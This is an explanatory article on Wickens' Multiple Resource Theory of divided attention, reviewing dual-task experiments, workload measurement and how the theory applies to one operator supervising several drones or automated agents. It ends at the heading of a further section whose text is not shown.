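# Wickens' Multiple Resource Theory and the human supervision of automated systems

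## How is divided attention measured, and what does a supervisor of automation do?

Multiple Resource Theory, which the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens has developed since 1980, describes how well people can do two things at once. Its central claim is that the mind has several separate resources, which are limited capacities that a person can divide between tasks. Two tasks that need the same resource, such as reading a map and watching the road, should interfere with each other more than two tasks that need different ones, such as listening to directions and watching the road. Wickens sorts the resources along four dimensions: the stage of processing, the type of material (spatial or verbal), the sense used (hearing or sight), and the type of vision (sharp central vision or vision across the whole field).

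Engineers use the theory to compare designs for cockpits, cars and control stations. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), Wickens stresses that the theory's predictions are relative. Engineers can use them to rank two interfaces by expected interference, but not to show that either is good enough. This limit matters when one person oversees several drones or software agents, because working out how many she can manage requires an absolute prediction.

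### The dual-task experiment

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher measures a person's performance on each of two tasks alone, then on both during the same period. Psychologists call doing both tasks in the same period time-sharing, whether the person works on them in parallel or switches back and forth.

In an invented example, a volunteer keeps a cursor on a moving target 90% of the time when that is her only task. When her only task is to answer sums she hears over headphones, she answers 20 a minute. When she does both at once, she stays on target 75% of the time and answers 16 sums a minute. The dual-task decrement, the loss on a task when a second one is added, is then 15 percentage points for tracking and 4 sums a minute for arithmetic. When the same sums appear on a screen instead, she still answers 20 a minute if that is her only task. But when she is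 also tracking, she stays on target only 60% of the time and answers 12 sums a minute, so both decrements are twice as large as they were with headphones.

Equal scores on two tasks do not guarantee equal effort, so it is too early to conclude that the eyes were the problem. In *Attention and Effort*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (1973) cites a 1959 experiment by Garvey and Taylor with two versions of a tracking task. People performed both equally well until the experimenters added mental arithmetic, which caused more errors in one version than in the other. That version had required more effort all along, but scores on the tracking task alone did not show the difference.

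The volunteer can also partly choose which task suffers. She might hold tracking at 90% and do much worse on the sums. This division of resources between tasks is her allocation policy, and a researcher who scores only one of the tasks will misread the result. Some researchers use the policy deliberately by telling people to protect a primary task and treating their score on a subsidiary task as a measure of the resources they had left. In a 1966 study by Brown, trainee drivers listened to repeated series of eight digits and had to spot the one digit that changed each time. At some stages of training, their scores on the digits distinguished the trainees who would eventually pass the course from those who would fail, while measures of their driving did not.

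Brown also saw the weakness of the method, which is that leftover capacity seems to depend on which subsidiary task the researcher picks. Tapping a steady rhythm is disrupted most by a task that needs many quick responses, whereas producing random digits is disrupted most by one with a heavy load of information. Kahneman recommends using a battery of subsidiary tasks.

### One channel or one pool

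Single-channel theory is the view that a person processes demanding tasks one at a time. Donald Broadbent placed the bottleneck early, at or just before the point where the brain works out what a stimulus is. When two messages arrive together, the listener takes in one and briefly retains the other unanalysed. A. T. Welford placed the bottleneck later, at the step that turns a perception into a response. Both explained the effect of difficulty by time, since a harder operation occupies the channel for longer and delays the next one more. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) wrote that the strict version predicts that two tasks done together should take the sum of their separate times.

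Keele tested something close to this in 1967. His subjects switched off a series of lights while counting backward by one, three or seven, and he varied the difficulty of the light task by changing how the controls matched the lights. People finished two easy tasks sooner by doing them together than by doing one after the other, but combining two hard tasks brought a marked loss. The time saved on easy tasks is evidence against a strictly serial mind, but weaker evidence against Welford's theory, which requires only that responses be chosen one at a time and allows other processing to overlap.

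A good experiment also supports Welford's version. Trumbo and Noble (1970) had people learn nonsense syllables while doing one of several side tasks. Freely choosing one of five buttons to press every three seconds disrupted the learning. Working out the rules behind a sequence of lights, without responding, seems harder but did not measurably disrupt it. One would expect this if choosing a response is the bottleneck. Kahneman replied that free choice probably takes more effort than it appears to, citing other studies in which people's pupils widened while they chose. He admitted that this argument, made without pupil measurements from Trumbo and Noble's experiment, was "hardly conclusive".

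Kahneman instead proposed a single-resource theory, in which all tasks share one general supply of mental effort and a person can divide it among several activities at once, rather than handling them one at a time. Harder tasks use more of it. He suggests asking a friend to do a complicated sum in his head while out for a stroll, and predicts that the friend will very likely stop walking. Walking and arithmetic have no obvious mechanism in common, so if they interfere with each other, they must share something general.

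The pool grows as demand raises arousal. Kahneman compares it to a power station that burns more fuel when somebody switches on a toaster. How hard a person works then depends mostly on the task and only a little on how much she wants to succeed. In 1968 he and two colleagues rewarded or fined people ten cents on some trials and two cents on others while recording the diameter of their pupils. The bigger stake had a marginal effect in an easy task and none in a harder one. He calls the study far from conclusive, and the stakes were small. He also argues that supply falls further behind demand as the load rises, so tasks begin to interfere well before the pool runs out.

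This account relies heavily on the idea of effort. *Is attention really effort?* (2018), a re-examination of the book, criticizes Kahneman for never clearly defining effort.

### The interference that the pool could not explain

Kahneman did not believe the pool accounted for everything. In his final chapter, he uses the term "structural interference" for losses that occur because two activities use the same mechanism of perception or response.

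In a 1968 experiment by Brooks, people studied a line diagram and then went round its corners from memory, answering "yes" for a corner at the extreme top or bottom and "no" otherwise. They answered aloud, by tapping with the left or right hand, or by pointing to printed columns of the two words. Pointing, which required looking, was by far the hardest. Brooks also had them hold a sentence in memory and go through it word by word, answering "yes" for a noun and "no" otherwise. For this task, speaking was by far the hardest. The difficulty depended on how closely the way of answering matched what people held in mind. If pointing simply used more of a general pool of resources than speaking did, it should have been harder than speaking in both tasks.

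Kahneman turns this into a general test. The experimenter takes two tasks, A and B, that are equally demanding alone, and combines each with a third task, C. If people perform worse on A with C than on B with C, total effort cannot explain the difference. Kahneman notes that B and C might instead make each other easier, but that too would be a structural effect. The invented comparison of headphones and screen above has this form, provided that the two kinds of sum are equally demanding alone.

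Some of Kahneman's contemporaries wanted to abandon the idea of a shared pool of attention. Allport, Antonis and Reynolds (1972) showed that experienced pianists could play from unfamiliar sheet music while repeating a spoken message aloud, with little sign of interference. They proposed that the mind is a set of special-purpose processors running in parallel. Kahneman replied by citing Peterson (1969), in which people solved anagrams in their heads while quickly counting or reciting the alphabet. People could combine these activities even though both are verbal, and how much they interfered depended mainly on the complexity of the task.

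So he kept both kinds of interference and accepted the price, which is that demands no longer simply add up:

demand of two tasks together ≥ demand of the first + demand of the second

Any excess on the left is structural interference. The size of the excess depends on the overlap between the tasks, which Kahneman had no systematic way to describe, and this makes the theory hard to use when designing a control station. Wickens read the book as a graduate student and counts it among the origins of his own theory. He says the single-pool account fell short in this final chapter.

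### The economics of attention

David Navon and Daniel Gopher supplied a more exact language. They set it out in a technical report, Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, and then in a journal article of nearly the same name, *On the economy of the human-processing system* (1979). They treat a person doing tasks as a farmer who divides land, labour and water between crops. In the report they write performance as

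P = f(STP, R)

where R is the amount of resources that the person invests. STP stands for "subject-task parameters", the things she cannot change at that moment, such as the faintness of a signal, the awkwardness of the controls or her own lack of practice. Demand is the amount of R that she needs in order to reach the level of performance she intends. It follows that a task has no fixed demand. Holding an aircraft within ten metres of its course takes more than holding it within a hundred, and takes more from a novice than from a veteran.

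In earlier work, published in 1975, Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow examined how much an extra unit of resources helps performance. They call performance resource-limited when more resources would improve it and data-limited when more resources would change nothing. Someone counting hens in a dim barn does better by concentrating, but only up to a point, after which they need more light. This distinction matters in dual-task experiments because a data-limited task can give up some of its resources without its score falling. Two tasks may therefore show no decrement and still share a resource.

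Navon and Gopher plot performance on one task against performance on the other. Suppose a person has a single pool of 100 units and two tasks, tracking and arithmetic. Each task needs 80 units for full performance, and performance falls in proportion when it gets less. If she gives tracking 80 units, arithmetic gets 20 and is performed at 25% of its full level. If she splits the pool evenly, she performs both at 62.5%. Plotted on the graph, the results of dividing the whole pool in different ways form a straight line, which shows the best she can do on the two tasks together. Norman and Bobrow call this kind of curve a performance operating characteristic. If each task had its own pool of at least 80 units, she could perform both fully at the same time, and the curve would be a square corner.

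Real pairs of tasks should fall in between, with a curve that bulges outward. In a farming example, picking eggplants takes five workers per tractor and harvesting potatoes takes one. A farmer has two tractors and two workers on potatoes, and one tractor and five workers on eggplants. If he moves one tractor and one worker from potatoes to eggplants, he loses half his potatoes but does not double his eggplants, because the eggplants now have two tractors but only six workers, so the resources he moved only partly match what the eggplants need. Navon and Gopher think it improbable that any two different tasks need exactly the same mixture of resources, so they expect straight lines to be rare.

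A single pair of decrements is one point on such a curve. To trace the whole curve, the researcher has to change the person's priorities by instructions or payment and measure again. Even then, the researcher can misread it. Sometimes one task stops improving however much the person neglects the other. Norman and Bobrow would conclude from this flat stretch that the first task had become data-limited. Navon and Gopher point out that it may still be short of resources of a kind that the neglected task has not released.

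### Workload and the red line

Mental workload is the relation between what tasks demand and the resources a person has available. Wickens divides it into one region where demand is below capacity, leaving the worker spare capacity for unexpected events, and another where demand exceeds capacity and performance breaks down. Human-factors specialists call the boundary the red line. A driver who keeps speeding up on a winding road crosses it when she can no longer keep to her lane.

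Multiple resource theory is not needed to explain that driver's performance, because she is doing only one task. In Wickens' view, it is also not needed for someone who does two tasks with capacity to spare. Separate resources matter mainly when several tasks together overload a person. The theory can then predict how much performance will decline and guide a redesign that ends the overload, for instance by moving a warning from the screen to a loudspeaker.

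Kahneman's account is less clear-cut, because supply falls short of demand long before it reaches its limit. He too expects little or no interference at low loads, so the two positions are closer than they look. But a gradual shortfall makes it hard to say where the line is, and Wickens concedes that nobody has a single scale of demand on which to mark it. That is to be expected if there are several resources, because an operator may have no visual capacity left while her hearing is idle, and one number cannot express both conditions.

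The easiest way to measure workload is to ask people, but their ratings do not always match their performance. Derrick and Wickens (1984), in *A Multiple Processing Resource Explanation of the Subjective Dimensions of Operator Workload*, compared ratings, task performance and heart measurements on the same sets of tasks. Ratings depended more on the number of tasks, while performance depended more on the difficulty of a single task, especially difficulty in responding. People also rated two identical tasks together as no harder than two different ones, although they performed reliably better with the different ones. The heart measurements, however, indicated a higher workload with the different tasks.

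Given these results, a designer who relied on ratings alone could miss the benefit that Multiple Resource Theory predicts. Thomas Sheridan, however, argued in 1980 that workload is a person's private experience of effort. By his definition, the ratings are right and performance measures something other than workload.

### What a supervisor does

Supervisory control means setting goals for automation, monitoring it and intervening when needed, instead of controlling it continuously. The person supervises an agent, which is any drone, robot, vehicle or program that acts for a time without continuous human control.

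The US Army's drones show how the job arose. According to Wickens and colleagues, in 2003 a crew of four operated each Hunter or Shadow reconnaissance drone. One person flew the aircraft and watched its instruments, another worked the camera and looked for targets, a third handled take-off and landing, and a commander directed the mission. The Army intended to have one operator both fly the aircraft and work the camera, and then to give that operator several aircraft.

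Such an operator does five kinds of work. She plans by choosing a route and deciding what to look for. She instructs the aircraft by entering new coordinates. She monitors its course, its instruments and the camera image, and she intervenes when a reading goes out of range or something on the ground deserves a closer look. Over time she also learns how often each thing changes and how much it matters. Moray compared earlier studies in 1986 and found that skilled pilots divided their glances more like an ideal observer than less skilled people did.

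Monitoring of this kind differs from searching a picture for a hidden object. Wickens and colleagues note that the supervisor watches processes that keep changing, cares more about events than about particular targets, and must decide when to look as well as where. So researchers measure how she divides her gaze among the displays, and give less weight to how fast she finds any one thing.

The operator's workload is uneven. For a while she may be able to ignore the flying and study the instruments. Then she spots a possible target and has to put the aircraft into a circling pattern and zoom the camera, and a gauge moves out of range before she has finished. With one aircraft, she has three tasks (flying, searching the image and checking the instruments), which form three pairs that can overlap in this way. With two aircraft, she has six tasks and fifteen pairs.

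## Which resources does the theory separate, and what is the evidence for each?

In Wickens' account, how poorly the operator performs any of the fifteen pairs of tasks depends on which resources the two tasks share, so predicting performance requires a list of resources. Navon and Gopher had not supplied one, since their mathematics works for any set of resources a task might use. Wickens arrived at his list in the late 1970s while studying the advantages and disadvantages of letting pilots talk to a cockpit computer and listen to it.

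### The 1980 review and its two tests

In a chapter published in 1980, Wickens reviewed more than 50 dual-task experiments to find what the easily combined pairs of tasks had in common. He tested whether people combine tasks better when the tasks use different structures, such as the eyes and the ears, than when they use the same one. He also tested whether people can perform the second task just as well when the first is made harder, a result he calls difficulty insensitivity.

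Suppose a volunteer tracks a moving target while answering 16 sums a minute over headphones. The researcher then makes the target move faster, and her time on target falls from 75% to 60%. If both tasks drew on one pool of resources, the faster target should use more of it, and she should answer fewer sums. If she still answers 16, the result is called difficulty insensitivity, and it suggests that the extra tracking effort drew on a resource that arithmetic does not need.

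This second test guards against a weakness in the first, that people may combine two tasks well simply because one is easy. But it can mislead too. The volunteer might respond to the faster target by tracking worse and trying no harder, and she would then do the sums just as well even if the two tasks shared all their resources. The same would happen if she had capacity to spare. A convincing experiment therefore needs separate evidence that the harder version demanded more of her.

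From the review, Wickens distinguished resources by stage, code and modality, which he pictures as the three edges of a cube. He later added a fourth distinction, the visual channel. The more levels two tasks share, the worse people should be at doing them together, but Wickens does not claim that people can combine tasks at different levels perfectly.

An early test covered the first three together. In *Task Dependent Differences and Individual Differences in Dual Task Performance*, Wickens, Mountford and Schreiner (1980) had 40 people track a target, judge spatial relations, classify digits and remember things they heard, doing each task alone and in various pairs. The tasks interfered with each other in the pattern expected if people have separate resources for different stages, senses and brain hemispheres. In *The Structural Constraints and Strategic Control of Resource Allocation*,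 Tsang and Wickens (1988) compared five pairs of tasks and found more interference in pairs that shared more resources. Wickens co-wrote both papers and contributed to much of the evidence below.

The forty-person experiment also tested whether some people are generally better at doing two things at once. If everyone has a single pool of resources and some pools are bigger, a person who copes well with one pair of tasks should cope well with others. Wickens and colleagues found little sign of this. They also cite McQueen, who in 1917 gave 35 twelve-year-olds four pairs of simple tasks, such as counting aloud by threes and crossing out the letter O, and found no general ability either. These results are only weak evidence against a single pool, because differences in practice could hide differences in pool size.

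### Stages: perceiving and thinking against acting

Wickens separates the resources used for perception and thought from those used to choose and carry out actions. Thought here includes working memory, which holds information in mind for a short time. A supervisor who studies a map while moving a joystick should therefore do better than one who studies a map while trying to remember another map.

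As evidence for this division, Wickens cites *P300 and Tracking Difficulty* (Isreal, Chesney and colleagues, 1980), in which people did a visual tracking task while silently counting tones. Each tone produced a P300, a wave of electrical activity recorded from the scalp about 300 milliseconds or more after an event the person has to classify. The wave cannot appear until the person has classified the event, and it shrinks when another task takes perceptual resources away. Since silent counting requires no movement, the size of the wave indicates how much perceptual and cognitive capacity the person is using for the tones.

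The wave was smaller when people tracked and counted tones than when they only counted. When the researchers made the tracked motion change more rapidly, the wave shrank no further. In Wickens' terms, tracking takes some perceptual resources, which explains the drop, but following a faster motion mainly takes more of the resources for action, which counting tones does not require. A second experiment ruled out the possibility that brain activity from moving the hand had caused the drop. A third replaced counting with a reaction-time task and established that the faster motion was harder to track, which must be shown separately before the unchanged wave can count as difficulty insensitivity.

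Later recordings complicate the earlier evidence. *Performance of Concurrent Tasks* (Wickens, Kramer and colleagues, 1983) used a tracking task in which the cursor jumped in steps, and each jump produced its own brain response. As the tracking became more demanding, the responses to the jumps grew and the responses to the second task's tones shrank. *Analysis of the Processing Requirements of a Complex Perceptual-Motor Task*, by Kramer and Wickens, also found that the P300 fell as the task became harder, at least in people who had practised enough.

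These results do not refute the stage distinction if the extra difficulty was of another kind. Tracking can become harder because the hand has to move more, or because the person has to watch more closely and predict what will happen. Only the second kind of difficulty should take resources from the tones. Isreal, Wickens and Donchin (1979), in *The Event-Related Brain Potential as a Selective Index of Display Load*, had already compared harder tracking with heavier display monitoring over six experiments. As the title indicates, they treated the brain response as an index of display load specifically. But a researcher can always explain an unwelcome result by deciding afterwards which stage the difficulty belonged to. Patsfall (1981), in *Implications of Dual-Task Performance Variables for Design of Generic Workstations*, a literature review for the US Navy, makes this complaint about an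 earlier study by North, who had to distinguish between kinds of mental transformation after the fact to explain the interference he found.

An experiment by Wickens and Kessel (1980), which Patsfall describes, is less open to that complaint. People had to detect failures in a simulated aircraft, either while flying it by hand or while watching an autopilot fly it. They were also given a second task, either more tracking or mental arithmetic. The extra tracking disrupted people flying by hand but not people watching the autopilot. Arithmetic did the reverse. Neither added task can simply have been the harder one, because each disrupted people in a condition where the other did not.

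For supervisors, this crossed pattern is probably the most important result on stages. An autopilot relieves the hands, but watching it shifts the load to the resources for perceiving and thinking. Oddly, people detected failures better when they flew by hand. Patsfall suggests this was because they could feel through the joystick what the aircraft was doing. The two conditions therefore differed in the information people received as well as in stage.

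Micalizzi and Wickens (1980), in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, used reaction times to study the same question. People monitored a changing system for failures and also did a Sternberg task, in which a person memorises a few items and then decides whether each new item belongs to the set. The researchers made the items harder to perceive in some conditions and the response more demanding in others. The task with harder-to-perceive items overlapped significantly with monitoring in the resources it used, which fits Wickens' view that watching a system mainly takes resources for perceiving and thinking.

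Logan (1978) is harder to reconcile with the theory. He gave people characters to classify while they held a list in memory, and made different stages of the classification harder in turn. If perception and memory share a resource, as Wickens holds, a longer list should have hurt performance most when the characters were hard to perceive. Logan found no such effect for perceiving, deciding or choosing a response, and concluded that those stages had become largely automatic. Shulman and Greenberg (1971), by contrast, had found that performance on perceptual tasks worsened as memory load rose. Patsfall, who reviews both, notes that most researchers disagree with Logan. Even so, the evidence that perceiving and acting use different resources is better than the evidence that perceiving and remembering share one.

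### Codes: spatial against verbal

The second distinction, between spatial and verbal material, applies at every stage. Wickens holds that the two use different resources when people perceive them, keep them in mind and respond, with manual control counting as spatial and speech as verbal. Brooks's experiment is still one of the clearest demonstrations of this. Pointing was hardest when people held a diagram in mind, and speaking was hardest when they held a sentence in mind.

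Wickens also cites work he did with Liu, in which people tracked while making decisions. Tracking, which is spatial and manual, suffered more when the decisions were spatial and when people answered by hand. Making one task harder also hurt performance on the other more in those conditions, so both of the tests from 1980 supported the same conclusion.

Other experiments varied only how people answered. McLeod (1977) found that a reaction-time task disrupted tracking more when people responded by hand than by voice. Harris, Owens and North (1978) combined tracking with a digit-substitution task, and performance fell less when people spoke their answers than when they typed them. However, Patsfall notes that only one of the study's several measures, the density of errors, showed a significant loss on the digit task. Comparing hand with voice also leaves the cause unclear, because a person with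 a joystick in one hand may type badly for reasons that have little to do with how the mind represents space. Brooks' experiment avoids this problem because speaking was the better way to answer one task and the worse way to answer the other.

A result from Allport, Antonis and Reynolds is cleaner in this respect because the experiment varied the material people had to memorise. Repeating speech aloud during memorisation impaired their memory for words considerably more than their memory for pictures.

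Practice may reduce the interference between tasks that share a resource. In an experiment by Hirst, Spelke and colleagues, two people learned to copy unrelated words from dictation while reading stories and understanding them. Both tasks are verbal, so the theory predicts substantial interference. The researchers took their success as evidence against any fixed capacity and proposed that attention is a skill that improves with practice. A follow-up paper, *Dividing Attention Without Alternation or Automaticity* (1980), addresses the alternative explanations that people switched back and forth between the tasks or that one task had become automatic. Wickens can answer that practice reduces demand, and that two undemanding tasks may share a resource without interfering. The experiment still shows that people can sometimes combine two tasks that use the same code, though it tested only two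 people, who had unusual training.

Tasks that use different codes can also interfere with each other. Rann and Almor (2022), in *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance*, had 74 students use a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a moving target while they did nothing else, took in short prompts, or answered the prompts aloud. The students heard the prompts through headphones in one experiment and read them on the simulator screen in the other, and in both they tracked worst when they had to answer. Their tracking got worse as they prepared to speak and began speaking, then steadily recovered while they were still talking.

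Steering is spatial and speech is verbal, so the code distinction cannot explain this loss. The stage distinction explains some of it, because planning a sentence and steering both require choosing an action. But Wickens' scheme assigns resources to a task as a whole. Rann and Almor point out that it does not account for demands that shift during a conversation, and in their data, demands shifted within a single spoken reply.

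### Senses: sight against hearing

Designers most readily use the distinction between sight and hearing, but Wickens applies it only to perception. The two senses use partly separate resources while a person is taking in information. Once she has understood a message, the sense that delivered it makes no difference to her thinking or her response.

Suppose a supervisor is reading a written report when a colleague starts talking to her over a headset. She reads one message and hears the other, but both tasks need general perceptual resources and both are verbal, so she will probably stop following one of them. Moving a message from the screen to the headset therefore removes only one source of conflict. A rising tone that signaled a rising temperature would conflict less with the report than speech does, because she would not have to process two streams of language.

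Rollins and Hendricks (1980) studied how far people can process two verbal messages at once, one on a screen and one heard. According to Patsfall, people could pick out particular words or categories of words on the screen, but they were worse at picking out target words they heard and written words that rhymed. Looking for a rhyme means attending to how a written word sounds, which seems to have competed with listening. A visual task can therefore still use resources needed for hearing.

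In most comparisons, people handled two tasks better when the tasks used different senses. Treisman and Davies (1973) found that people monitored two streams of signals faster and more accurately when one was visible and the other audible. Wickens, Mountford and Schreiner (1981) reported the same advantage for their pairs of tasks, with few exceptions. In one exception, people did slightly better on pairs of visual tasks with discrete responses than on pairs that mixed sight and hearing.

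Alais, Morrone and Burr (2006), in *Separate attentional resources for vision and audition*, tested the idea with much simpler tasks. They measured thresholds, the smallest difference in visual contrast or in pitch a person can reliably detect. Judging pitches or chords at the same time did not affect people's contrast thresholds, and a visual task had virtually no effect on their pitch thresholds. A second task in the same sense did raise the thresholds. This is a stronger separation than Wickens predicts, since he expects visual and auditory tasks to compete somewhat for general perceptual resources. These fine discriminations may require so little thought and action that the tasks have almost nothing left to compete for.

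Wickens predicts that using both sight and hearing is an advantage when two tasks need attention during the same period. Wickens and Boles discuss an experiment by LaBerge and others that seems to conflict with this, because people responded about 100 milliseconds more slowly when a signal arrived through the sense they were not expecting. But those people had only one signal to answer at a time, and the delay occurred when they had prepared for the wrong one.

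#### How much of the benefit comes from the eyes' movements?

Two visual displays are usually in different places, and a person cannot see both sharply at once. If people perform better when speech replaces one of the displays, the reason may be that they no longer have to look back and forth. That improvement would be useful, but it would not be evidence of separate mental resources.

In their 2003 report on drones, Wickens and colleagues collected experiments on how the distance between displays affects performance. Martin-Emerson and Wickens (1992) paired a tracking display with a second display that required quick responses. They found that tracking worsened and responses slowed only when the two were more than 6.4 degrees of visual angle apart. (A thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees.) Schons and Wickens (1993) found that performance dropped beyond 7.5 degrees, and dropped more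 when the displays were cluttered. Andre and Cashion (1993) found that tracking error grew steadily with distance and rose sharply past 56 degrees, where people have to turn their heads.

Wickens and Liu tried to reproduce the advantage that Treisman and Davies had reported, and concluded that it probably arose because the original experiment had not controlled eye movements. They also reviewed studies that combined a continuous visual task with an occasional signal. When the displays were apart, scanning accounted for most of the disadvantage of using sight for both. When the displays were not separated, the remaining disadvantage seemed to come less from competition for visual resources than from a peculiarity of sound, which the next part describes.

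The practical benefit of spoken messages therefore depends largely on the layout of the workstation. A supervisor with several widely spaced screens can expect a large benefit from hearing a message instead of reading it, but much less if the displays fit within a few degrees of visual angle. The threshold experiments still suggest that sight and hearing use partly separate mental resources, though their tasks are far simpler than a supervisor's.

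### Why sound can help one task and harm the other

When an occasional task uses speech or other sounds instead of visual signals, people often do that task better but do a continuous visual task worse. Both should improve if the tasks no longer compete for the same resource. Researchers call this effect auditory preemption because the sound interrupts whatever the person was doing. They do not find it when both tasks are visual.

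A person can hear a sound wherever she is looking, and it is hard to ignore. Speech is also gone once spoken, so she has to deal with it immediately, whereas she can leave text until a convenient point. A sound can therefore preempt an ongoing task, shifting resources to another task even against her own priorities. Wickens treats this preemption as a matter of allocation policy, separate from resource conflict.

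Iani and Wickens (2004), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, tested how well sound attracts attention. Forty qualified pilots flew curved approaches in a simulator. During the last approach, a weather system on the map unexpectedly changed direction. For half the pilots, the movement on the map was the only cue. The other half also heard a call from air traffic control about a thunderstorm on the shorter path. Some pilots in each half had a display that showed their route as a tunnel through the terrain, and the rest had a conventional layout. Afterwards, the pilots reported whether they had noticed the change:

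| Display | Visual cue only | Visual cue and spoken call |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0% | 40% |
| Tunnel | 40% | 80% |

The call added 40 percentage points with either display. Each group had only ten pilots, however, and with the tunnel display the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The pilots who heard the call also got two cues instead of one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of hearing a cue from the effect of getting a second one. It still shows that trained pilots can miss a moving storm on a map in front of them, and that a spoken call makes this less likely.

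Pilots using the tunnel display strayed from the path by 15 metres on average, compared with 203 metres with the conventional display, and they also noticed the weather more often. The researchers had worried that the tunnel would absorb the pilots so much that they would miss the weather. Perhaps it made flying easy enough to leave them with spare attention.

The harm that sound does to the continuous task varies more than the help it gives to the interrupting one. Iani and Wickens cite an experiment by Ho and others (2004) with a simulated air traffic control task. Under some circumstances, people switched to an interrupting task sooner when it was auditory, but using sound had no visible effect on the control task. By contrast, Morey, Thomas and McCarley (2018), in *Redundant-target processing is robust against changes to task load*, cite earlier findings that presenting a signal to eye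 and ear together disrupted tracking. Designers should therefore reserve sound for messages important enough to justify an interruption, such as a warning that a drone operator must not miss.

### Focal against ambient vision

Wickens added the fourth distinction later, and it applies only to sight. He proposes that focal and ambient vision have separate resources. Focal vision recognises objects and fine detail, as in reading text or identifying a symbol, and depends mostly on the centre of the visual field. Ambient vision covers the whole field, including the edges, and gives a sense of orientation and movement. A person who reads a letter while walking down a corridor uses focal vision to read and ambient vision to avoid the walls. Wickens' main applied example is a driver who keeps the car in its lane while glancing down at a screen.

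Vision at the edges of the visual field differs from ambient vision, as the experiments of Morey and colleagues illustrate. They asked 120 students to look for the letter T in two positions about 22 degrees from the centre of a screen, where the letter L could appear instead. Some students also used a joystick to track a target moving along an arc nearer the centre. Tracking slowed their detection of the letters but did not change how efficiently they handled two letters at once. The researchers measured this efficiency by comparing response times to two letters with those expected from two independent processes racing each other.

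Telling a T from an L is object recognition wherever the letter appears, so it needs focal vision. Wickens would expect it to compete with tracking, and the slower detection does not contradict his theory. A finding by Leibowitz and Appelle, which Morey and colleagues also cite, is harder to reconcile with it. When people had a task at the centre of vision, a spot of light at the edge had to be brighter for them to detect it, and the harder the central task, the brighter the spot had to be. The central task interfered with detecting the light even though detection requires no reading or recognition.

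Detecting a light is also not quite the same as judging one's own movement, so the question remains open. The distinction between focal and ambient vision probably helps a supervisor less than the theory's other distinctions do, because she spends most of her time reading gauges, maps and camera images, which all require focal vision.

### Testing sense and content together

Most experiments vary one distinction at a time. Fleming, Njoroge and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory modality and information domain contribute jointly to dual-task interference*, varied both the sense and the kind of information. Twenty young adults saw or heard a sequence of four brief stimuli from different places, separated by short or long gaps. They had to remember either the rhythm or the places, depending on the block. A second sequence followed five and a half seconds later, and they judged whether the remembered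 feature was the same.

On some trials, people also did a listening task during the wait, judging either the timing or the location of sounds. They generally made more errors when this task used the same sense or kind of information as what they were remembering, and made the most when both tasks involved the timing of sounds. In that condition, their pupils also widened more and began to widen sooner, which suggests extra effort. When people were remembering something they had seen, they made too few errors to reveal differences, but brain recordings still showed some interference between tasks with the same kind of information.

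This result supports Wickens' general idea but does not fit his cube well. He separates sight from hearing only in perception, but here the sense through which people had received something still mattered while they were holding it in memory. His codes also include only spatial and verbal information, which leaves out rhythm.

Fleming and colleagues explain their results by two networks in the front of the brain, one favouring sound and timing and the other sight and location. Remembering where a sound came from appears to recruit the visual network, and remembering the rhythm of flashes appears to recruit the auditory one. On this account, sense and content are linked, whereas the dimensions of Wickens' cube are independent of each other.

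The design limits the conclusions. The task during the wait was always auditory, so the researchers did not test how a visual interruption affects visual memory. They also had to fix the rhythm in the condition where people remembered the locations of sounds, because the task was otherwise too difficult, and this made the conditions less comparable.

### Why these four, and not seventeen?

Wickens requires a dimension to have a plausible basis in the brain and to correspond to a fairly simple design decision. Without these criteria, one could divide the mind in countless ways and claim a separate resource for each part.

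| Dimension | Levels | Proposed basis in the brain | A decision for the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Perception and thought; action | Areas behind the central sulcus (the groove that marks the back of the frontal lobe); areas in front of it | Can people steer while searching a display or rehearsing a message? |
| Code | Spatial; verbal | Right hemisphere; left hemisphere, in most people | Keyboard or voice? Graphs or digits? |
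| Modality, in perception only | Sight; hearing | Visual cortex; auditory cortex | Text, spoken words or tones? |
| Visual channel, in sight only | Focal; ambient | Ventral pathway; dorsal pathway | None among his examples |

The division between stages matches the brain only approximately. Wickens places perception and thought behind the central sulcus, but the networks that Fleming and colleagues associate with attention and working memory lie in front of it, in the region he assigns to action. This weakens the claim that anatomy supports dividing the stages exactly where he does, but it does not overturn the behavioural evidence that they are separate.

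Engineers who estimate workload often use a simplified version of the cube with four channels: visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor (movement). The visual and auditory channels are the two senses within perception, the cognitive channel is thought, and the psychomotor channel is action. This version separates thinking from perceiving, which Wickens groups together, and drops the distinction between spatial and verbal. Remembering a route and remembering a call sign therefore both count as cognitive, though Wickens expects the first to interfere more with other spatial tasks and the second with other verbal tasks.

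Other researchers have listed different resources. Polson and Friedman (1988) proposed only two, one for each hemisphere of the brain. David Boles used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of measurements that rise and fall together, and arrived at 17 resources, 14 of them perceptual. These include separate resources for judging position, judging quantity, hearing language and hearing emotion. Under his scheme, reading a position from a map and a level from a fuel gauge should conflict less than under Wickens' model, where both tasks are visual and spatial.

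Boles and his colleagues found that pairs of tasks with more overlap on their list had larger dual-task decrements, so his scheme passes the same basic test. Wickens (2007), in *How Many Resources and How to Identify Them?*, presents it as a different method of assessing resources. A year later he had a reservation: a larger set of resources is harder to match with places in the brain, although imaging may eventually help. A longer list also gives researchers more ways to explain a result after the fact, and designers more to rate before they can compare two screens.

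Touch is the most obvious candidate to add to the theory, and Wickens lists it among the open problems as a possible third sense beside sight and hearing. Castle (2007), in a thesis on cockpit displays, explains that touch is attractive because pilots' visual load is close to saturation while their sense of touch is little used. She takes the theory to imply that signals through the skin will not interfere with signals to the eyes or ears, but notes that neuroscientists now doubt whether the brain separates the senses as neatly as this requires.

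Wickens' claim is weaker, since he expects even sight and hearing to share some perceptual resources. Fleming and colleagues cite earlier work in which a perceptual task disrupted memory more when the task and the memory both involved touch than when they involved different senses. One would expect this if touch had some resources of its own. But if a vibration on the wrist signals that a drone is low on fuel, the supervisor still has to remember what the vibration means, decide which drone to bring home and enter the command.

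## Could a bottleneck or confusion between tasks explain the same results?

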